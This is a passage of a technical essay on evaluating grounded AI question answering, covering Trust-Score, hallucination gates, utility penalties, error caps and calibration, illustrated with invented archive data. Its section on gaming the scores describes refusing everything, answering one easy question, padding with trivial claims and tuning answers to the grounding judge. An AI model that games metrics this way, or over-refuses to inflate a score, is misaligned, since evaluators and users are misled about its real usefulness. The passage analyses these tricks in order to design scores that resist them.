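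Small groups are the hardest to certify. A single group needs 29 answers without an error to certify a 10% cap at 95% confidence. If five groups split the 5% chance of a wrong certification equally, each needs 44 answers without an error.

Suppose 66 of the archive's 106 grounded assertions come from typed documents and 40 from handwritten ones, and all four errors concern handwriting. The overall certificate for a 10% cap would still hold, even though the observed error rate on handwritten documents is 10%. If the archive had chosen these two groups in advance, it could test each at 97.5% certainty. The upper bounds would be 5.4% for typed documents and about 24% for handwritten ones. The archive could then show only the answers from typed documents, and coverage would fall from 53% to 33%. If the true error rate on handwritten documents is 10%, the archive would have to correct the transcripts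 to recover the lost coverage, because adding test questions would not lower that rate.

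## Scoring coverage, grounding and calibration together

The grounding gate reduces the archive assistant's wrong answers from 26 to 4. It also withholds 16 correct answers and leaves unanswered 14 more questions that the documents could settle. To decide whether the gate is worth using, the archive has to weigh these changes against each other. Evaluators do this by averaging several measures, giving no credit to work that fails a particular test, or assigning a value to each possible outcome.

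### Averaging the measures

Song, Sim and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Enhancing Trustworthiness of LLMs in RAG through Grounded Attributions*, introduced Trust-Score for systems that answer from retrieved documents. It has three parts with equal weight:

Trust-Score = (refusal + correctness + citations) / 3

The refusal part averages the F1 scores for refusing and for answering. For the correctness part, the evaluator lists the claims a good answer should contain, drops those the documents do not support, and calculates the share of the remaining claims that the system's answer includes. Precision is the average of this share over the questions the system answered, recall is the average over the answerable questions, and the correctness score is the F1 of the two. In the citation part, recall is the share of statements that the cited documents entail, and precision is the share of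 citations that help support a statement.

Dropping unsupported claims stops a model from gaining points by reciting from memory. The archive assistant's 16 correct but ungrounded answers therefore earn nothing for correctness. Suppose that the assistant cites one transcript with each assertion, and that it cites the right one whenever the assertion is grounded. Using the archivist's labels of which questions are answerable, the scores are:

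| Part of Trust-Score (invented data) | All assertions shown | With the grounding gate |
|---|---:|---:|
| Refusal | 0.73 | 0.82 |
| Correctness | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| Citations | 0.74 | 1.00 |
| Trust-Score | 0.73 | 0.88 |

The gate improves all three parts of Trust-Score. But Trust-Score doesn't account for how serious an error is, so the gate raises the score just as much for a trivia game as for a pharmacy.

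An average can also hide a very low component score. Song and colleagues tested versions of LLaMA-3-8b, an open-weight model from 2024, on 948 questions from the ASQA dataset, of which 610 could be answered from the documents.

| Version of LLaMA-3-8b | Answered | Refusal | Correctness | Citations | Trust-Score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Two worked examples in the prompt | 1.5% | 28.6 | 3.0 | 86.5 | 39.4 |
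| Answers from memory, citations added afterward | 77.5% | 53.3 | 33.0 | 28.0 | 38.1 |
| FRONT, an earlier training method | 99.1% | 41.6 | 62.3 | 66.1 | 56.7 |
| Trust-Align, the researchers' training method | 56.4% | 65.5 | 53.9 | 88.3 | 69.2 |

The first version answered only 14 questions but still scored slightly higher than the second, because the citation part of the score covers only the answers a system gives. Trust-Align raised the total by 12.6 points over FRONT, although correctness fell by 8.3 points. Song and colleagues attribute the fall to correctness recall, which favors models that rarely refuse.

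Two systems can also reach nearly the same total in different ways. On another question set, the Trust-Align version scored 54.9 and GPT-4 scored 54.7. GPT-4 did better on correctness (41.3 against 27.4) and worse on refusal (52.9 against 67.1). A user who mainly needs answers might prefer GPT-4, even though its total is slightly lower.

One alternative is to report the worst part instead of the average. *Causal-Audit* (Ruiz, Arana-Catania and colleagues, 2026) does this when checking whether time-series data are suitable for methods that infer causes. It estimates four kinds of risk and uses the highest, because an average could hide one severe problem. By the same rule, the first two versions of LLaMA-3-8b would score 3.0 and 28.0.

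Averaging can even penalize an improvement. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, AA-Omniscience contributes up to 15 points to the company's general index, 10 for accuracy and 5 for one minus the hallucination rate. A model that refused every question would get 5 of the 15. Claude Fable 5.2 gets about 10. Suppose it correctly answered another 1% of the questions, all previously refused. It would gain 0.10 points for accuracy but lose 0.14 because its hallucination rate would rise, as the archive assistant's did in the same situation. The net loss is tiny, but replacing refusals with correct answers should not lower a model's score at all.

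### Gates that void the work

A gate is a scoring rule under which success elsewhere cannot make up for a particular kind of failure. Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark* uses a gate in scoring 120 private legal tasks across 24 practice areas. Three judge models each decide whether a document meets every criterion for its task, and the task's score is the share of judges that pass it. The score becomes zero if a separate check against the case documents confirms a material hallucination, meaning a false statement that would mislead a reader on a substantive point. Artificial Analysis added the check after Harvey's studies found that hallucinations strongly affected which documents lawyers preferred.

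| System, at its maximum setting | Criteria met | Material hallucinations per task | Gated score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Astra for Law 6.2 | 94.4% | 0.03 | 20.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 93.8% | 0.06 | 15.0% |
| Muse Wonder Full | 95.5% | 0.62 | 13.1% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 96.0% | 1.68 | 8.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 91.0% | 0.75 | 7.2% |

Of the 15 entries on the published leaderboard, Muse Spark meets the most criteria but ranks tenth. If its hallucinations were spread randomly across the tasks, about 19% of its documents would be free of them, compared with 94% of GPT-6.2 Astra's. The gate reveals this difference, which an average of criteria met and hallucinations avoided could hide.

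The strict standard discards a lot of information, since a document with one material hallucination scores the same as one with ten. Artificial Analysis' *Announcing Harvey LAB-AA* (2026) reports that even in the first version of the test, which had no gate yet, 13 of the 28 models scored zero because they did not meet every criterion on any task. Small differences near the top are also unreliable, since the 1.9 points between GPT-6.2 Astra and Muse Wonder amount to about two tasks. Artificial Analysis therefore also publishes a score that tolerates one or two missed criteria, though that score still applies the gate.

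The gate does not encourage a system to decline work it cannot do reliably, because a document with a material hallucination scores zero, the same as no document. It therefore creates the same incentive to guess as ordinary accuracy, but for whole tasks. To make declining worthwhile, the evaluator would have to score a document with a material hallucination below zero.

Some scores combine a pass-or-fail condition with an average. In AutomationBench-AA, a test of office software tasks, an agent scores zero if it breaks a guardrail. Otherwise, its score is the share of objectives it completed. *GRACE* (2026) trains models with a similar combination. A response in the wrong format earns nothing, and one that answers when it should refuse, or refuses when it should answer, earns credit only for its format. If the model was right to answer, it also earns a weighted sum of scores for its evidence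 and its answer.

### Giving each outcome a value

The penalty L already gives values to correct answers, wrong answers and refusals. We can also deduct g for a correct answer that the documents do not support, and c for an unjustified refusal.

| Outcome (invented data) | Value | All assertions shown | With the grounding gate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Grounded and correct | 1 | 102 | 102 |
| Grounded and wrong | −L | 4 | 4 |
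| Ungrounded and correct | 1 − g | 16 | 0 |
| Ungrounded and wrong | −L | 22 | 0 |
| Justified refusal | 0 | 36 | 60 |
| Unjustified refusal | −c | 20 | 34 |

With g and c both at zero, the average scores per question are:

| Penalty L (invented data) | All assertions shown | With the grounding gate |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 0.59 | 0.51 |
| 1 | 0.46 | 0.49 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| 9 | −0.58 | 0.33 |

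The gate gives up 16 points for correct answers but avoids a loss of 22L, so it raises the score once L exceeds 16/22, or about 0.73. This penalty corresponds to a threshold t of 0.42, which is also the share of ungrounded assertions that are correct. At penalties of 1 and above, the gate also scores higher than all three of the assistant's confidence thresholds, the best of which scores 0.28 at L = 3.

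The deduction g makes the gate more attractive. The archive now gives up only 16(1 − g) points, so the gate pays when

L > 16(1 − g) / 22

Suppose a correct answer saves a reader 20 minutes, but the reader spends 10 of those minutes checking it if it has no source. Then g is 0.5, and the gate is worth using once the penalty L exceeds 0.36. If correct but ungrounded answers are worth nothing, g is 1 and the gate is worth using at any positive penalty.

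A penalty of c for each refusal lowers the threshold for answering to (L − c)/(1 + L), the formula UtilityBench applies to answerable questions. Ruiz and colleagues derive an equivalent rule, under which the program recommends a method only if the method's risk of failure is below (1 + c)/(1 + L) in the notation used here. They then set the program's actual cutoffs by experiment to keep expected failures below 20%.

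If only unjustified refusals are penalized by c, as in the outcome table, the system must also estimate the probability q that the documents settle the question. The threshold becomes (L − cq)/(1 + L). Since the gate adds 14 unjustified refusals, it is worth using when L exceeds (16(1 − g) + 14c)/22. With g = 0, that is about 1.4 when c = 1, compared with 0.73 when c = 0.

The values assigned to each outcome can change a ranking, so an evaluator should test more than one set. *AgentAbstain* (2026) tests whether agents hold back from actions they should not take. In 17.8% of the runs that called for holding back, the agent took no critical action but did not tell the user why. The benchmark counts these runs as failures. Giving them half credit hardly changed the order of the 17 models (the rank correlation with the original order was 0.958). With full credit, the correlation fell to 0.809,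 and Kimi K2.5 gained 24.1 points.

Rewarding justified refusals also lets a system score well by refusing everything when the documents cannot settle most of the questions. *Lost in Contrast* (2026), which tests models that answer questions about images, gives one point for a correct answer or a justified refusal and none for anything else. The archive assistant would score 0.77 on this scale, or 0.81 with the gate. Refusing everything would score 0.30, because the documents cannot settle 30% of the questions. If they could not settle 90%, it would score 0.90. If justified refusals earned no points, refusing everything could never score above zero.

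### Capping errors instead of pricing them

An archive that cannot agree on L can instead set a cap on errors and choose the setting that gives the most grounded correct assertions within it. The assistant gives 102 grounded correct assertions with or without the gate, but 18.1% of its assertions are wrong without the gate and 3.8% with it, so the gated version is at least as good under any cap. The utility score favored the ungated version when L was below 0.73 because that score gave full credit to correct but ungrounded answers. The capped measure gives them no credit, which is equivalent to setting g at 1.

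A cap on errors also implies a judgment about how much harm an error does relative to the good of a correct assertion. Lowering the confidence threshold from 0.97 to 0.85 adds three correct assertions for each wrong one, and lowering it further to 0.70 adds only 1.4. An archive whose cap allows the first change but not the second treats one error as cancelling between 1.4 and 3 correct assertions. If its readers think an error does five times as much harm as a correct assertion does good, the cap is too loose.

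To get high coverage under a cap, the system has to rank its answers well, and it may have several imperfect signals to rank them by. Oehri, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Trusted Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, describe UniCR, a method that merges these signals into a single probability that the answer is correct. It works as follows:

1. The model generates several answers, usually three, and the program measures how far they agree.
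2. The program checks what share of the answer's claims the retrieved passages support, and whether any passage contradicts them.
3. It adds other signals, such as the likelihood of the answer's words or, for computer code, the results of test runs.
4. A small statistical model, trained on answers already marked right or wrong, converts the signals into a probability.
5. The system shows the answer if this probability is above a threshold chosen to meet an error budget. Otherwise it refuses and gives the main reason, such as contradictory evidence.

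Oehri and colleagues report that UniCR's calibration error was 18% to 35% lower than that of rescaled word probabilities. On question answering, the area under its risk-coverage curve was 12% to 25% lower than that of simpler confidence thresholds, and on code it was 9% to 18% lower. With a 5% risk budget, the error rate among its answers averaged between 4.8% and 5.3%, depending on the task. Generating one answer instead of three reduced coverage at that budget by 2 to 4 points. The paper gives these results only as ranges, so it is hard to tell how they vary between models and datasets.

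The paper's guarantee also rests on a flawed formula, which sets the threshold using the probabilities assigned to wrong answers. With α at 5%, the formula as printed would let through about 95% of wrong answers. The researchers presumably meant to let through only 5%, but that still would not cap the error rate among assertions. The archive assistant would give 58 wrong answers if it answered everything, so about three would get through. That is an error rate of 3% if it asserts 100 answers, but 15% if it asserts only 20. The archive could get the guarantee it wants by applying a certified threshold to UniCR's probability.

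Merging the signals also means that grounding counts only as a clue to correctness. An unsupported answer could still get a high probability if the model repeated it consistently. An archive that values support for its own sake can set a higher threshold for ungrounded answers. Leaving refusal charges aside, such an answer is worth showing when p(1 − g) − L(1 − p) is positive, or

p > L / (1 + L − g)

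With L = 3 and g = 0.5, a grounded answer needs a 75% chance of being correct and an ungrounded one needs 86%. This rule combines grounding with calibrated confidence, and the answers that pass it determine coverage.

### Ways to game the scores

A developer who knows the scoring rule may find ways to raise a score without helping anyone. The next table compares five such tricks, using the first three scores on the archive's 200 questions with g and c set to zero.

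| Trick | Trust-Score | Gated pass rate | Utility per question | Cap on errors among assertions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse everything | 0.08 | 0 | 0 | No errors, but no correct answers |
| Answer one easy question and refuse the rest | 0.42 | 0.005 | 0.005 | One correct answer and no errors |
| Add trivial true claims | Can raise the citation part | No gain | No gain | Lowers the error rate if each claim counts separately |
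| Cite every document | Lowers the score | No direct effect | No direct effect | No direct effect |
| Tune answers to the grounding judge | Can raise the citation part | Can hide false statements | Avoids the deduction g, but not L | Can inflate the count of grounded answers |

A single answer with a correct citation raises the score from 0.08 to 0.42 because it makes the citation part perfect. Similarly, in Song and colleagues' results, a version of LLaMA-2-7b that refused every ASQA question scored 8.8 out of 100, and the version of LLaMA-3-8b that answered 14 questions scored 39.4. An evaluator could prevent the jump by multiplying the citation part by coverage or by requiring a minimum coverage.

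Trivial claims distort scores most when evaluators count claims instead of questions. Suppose the assistant adds a supported but useless sentence, such as "The mill was in this county", to each of its 144 assertions. It would then make 288 claims, of which 26 are wrong. Its error rate would fall from 18.1% to 9.0% and meet a 10% cap, although readers would get the same 26 errors. Padding can also raise the citation part of Trust-Score. A reply whose only statement is unsupported has a citation recall of zero, but adding three sentences copied from the documents, with correct citations, raises it to 0.75. Evaluators can remove this advantage by scoring each question once or by dividing errors by the number of questions.

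Trust-Score penalizes irrelevant citations. If the assistant cited five transcripts with every assertion, at most one of them relevant, its citation precision would fall from 0.74 to 0.15 and its Trust-Score from 0.73 to 0.57. The utility score would not change, because the archivist compares each assertion with all the transcripts, but readers would have to open up to four useless documents for each answer. If a judge reads only the cited documents, an assistant can be sure of including the right one by citing every document, so the evaluator should limit the number of citations.

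Tuning a system to the judge that scores it is harder to prevent. Song and colleagues chose the bad examples for Trust-Align's training partly by the same citation and correctness measures that make up Trust-Score, so some of the improvement may be adaptation to the measure. Scoring the answers with a different judge, or having people check a sample of the accepted ones, could help estimate how much.

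Suppose the archive used an automatic judge for its gate, and the judge accepted 30 of a tuned assistant's 38 ungrounded assertions. The judge would then count 94% of all assertions as grounded, when the true figure is 74%. If those 30 were correct as often as the other ungrounded assertions, the gated score at L = 3 would fall from 0.45 to about 0.25. The problem would show up in the utility score because correctness is determined by the archivist's key, not the judge. A score based only on the judge's verdicts would rise.

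### Why calibration stays outside the total

Adding a fourth term for calibration would let a system raise its total score without improving its answers. If that term were based on expected calibration error, the assistant could raise its total by stating a confidence of 0.82 every time, although readers would get the same answers with less informative confidence.

Adding the Brier score avoids that problem but partly counts the same decisions twice. Moon notes that scores of this kind are mixtures of threshold scores. To see why, suppose a system states a confidence s and asserts whenever s is above t. Let a wrong assertion cost t and a withheld correct answer cost 1 − t. Doubling the average cost over all thresholds from 0 to 1 gives

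- for a wrong answer, 2 ∫₀ˢ t dt = s²
- for a correct answer, 2 ∫ₛ¹ (1 − t) dt = (1 − s)²

These are the squared differences that make up the Brier score. If the archive added the Brier score to a utility with L = 3, the total would count the decision at t = 0.75 twice and include decisions at thresholds the archive never uses.

Refusals cause a further difficulty because the evaluator has to invent a confidence for them. In *Calibrated Selective Fact-Checking via Evidence Chain Evaluation*, Yang (2026) tested a fact-checking agent on 95 claims. The agent judged 89, 87 of them correctly, and returned "uncertain" for the other six. A simpler system that searched the web and always gave a verdict judged 93 correctly. Both systems made two errors, but the simpler one gave six more correct answers, so it has the higher utility at any L.

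The simpler system also had the better Brier score, 0.021 against 0.039, but this is weak evidence that the agent was worse calibrated. Yang treated each "uncertain" as a confidence of 50%, which added 0.016 to the agent's score. On the 89 claims the agent judged, its Brier score was about 0.024. With only 95 claims, the remaining difference could easily be due to chance.

Calibration is more useful for diagnosing why a system has low utility. At L = 4, trusting the assistant's stated confidence lowers the archive's score by 10 points over the 200 questions, or 0.05 per question. The grounding gate would make a bigger difference, raising the score from 0.20 to 0.43. The archive should therefore deal with ungrounded answers before recalibrating.

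Some readers see the confidence figure and decide for themselves whether to rely on the answer, so calibration directly affects the outcome. If the archive knows roughly which thresholds its readers use, it can calculate the utility at each threshold and average the results. This is better than adding a separate calibration term with an arbitrary weight.

### A minimal report

A single total depends on values that another user may not share, so an evaluator should also publish the counts behind it. For the archive assistant, these are the six counts in the "All assertions shown" column of the outcome table. A reader can use them to recalculate the score for any L, g and c. The evaluator should also state the risk budget, who set it and whether they set it before the test. Here the budget is L = 3, based on the estimate of readers' time, with g and c at zero.

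| Measure (invented data) | Result | 95% interval |
|---|---:|---:|
| Coverage | 144/200 = 72% | 65% to 78% |
| Wrong, as share of assertions | 26/144 = 18% | 13% to 25% |
| Wrong, as share of all questions | 26/200 = 13% | 9% to 18% |
| Correct, if grounded | 102/106 = 96% | 91% to 99% |
| Correct, if ungrounded | 16/38 = 42% | 28% to 58% |
| Refusal precision | 36/56 = 64% | 51% to 76% |
| Refusal recall | 36/60 = 60% | 47% to 71% |
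| Average score at L = 3 | 0.20 | 0.02 to 0.38 |

If the system states its confidence, the report should include a table of confidence against accuracy with these figures. It should also say who or what judged correctness and grounding. If a program did, the report should give the program's error rates on a sample that people checked, including answers the program accepted. The intervals would be wider if many questions relied on the same transcript.

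Because the interval for ungrounded assertions is wide, the penalty above which the gate improves the score could be anywhere from about 0.4 to 1.4. Both versions of the assistant are given the same questions, so the archivist should compare them by calculating the difference in score on each question and averaging the differences. At L = 3, the gate adds 0.25 points per question, with an interval from 0.11 to 0.39. At L = 1, it adds 0.03, with an interval from −0.03 to 0.09, so 200 questions are too few to tell whether the gate helps at that penalty.
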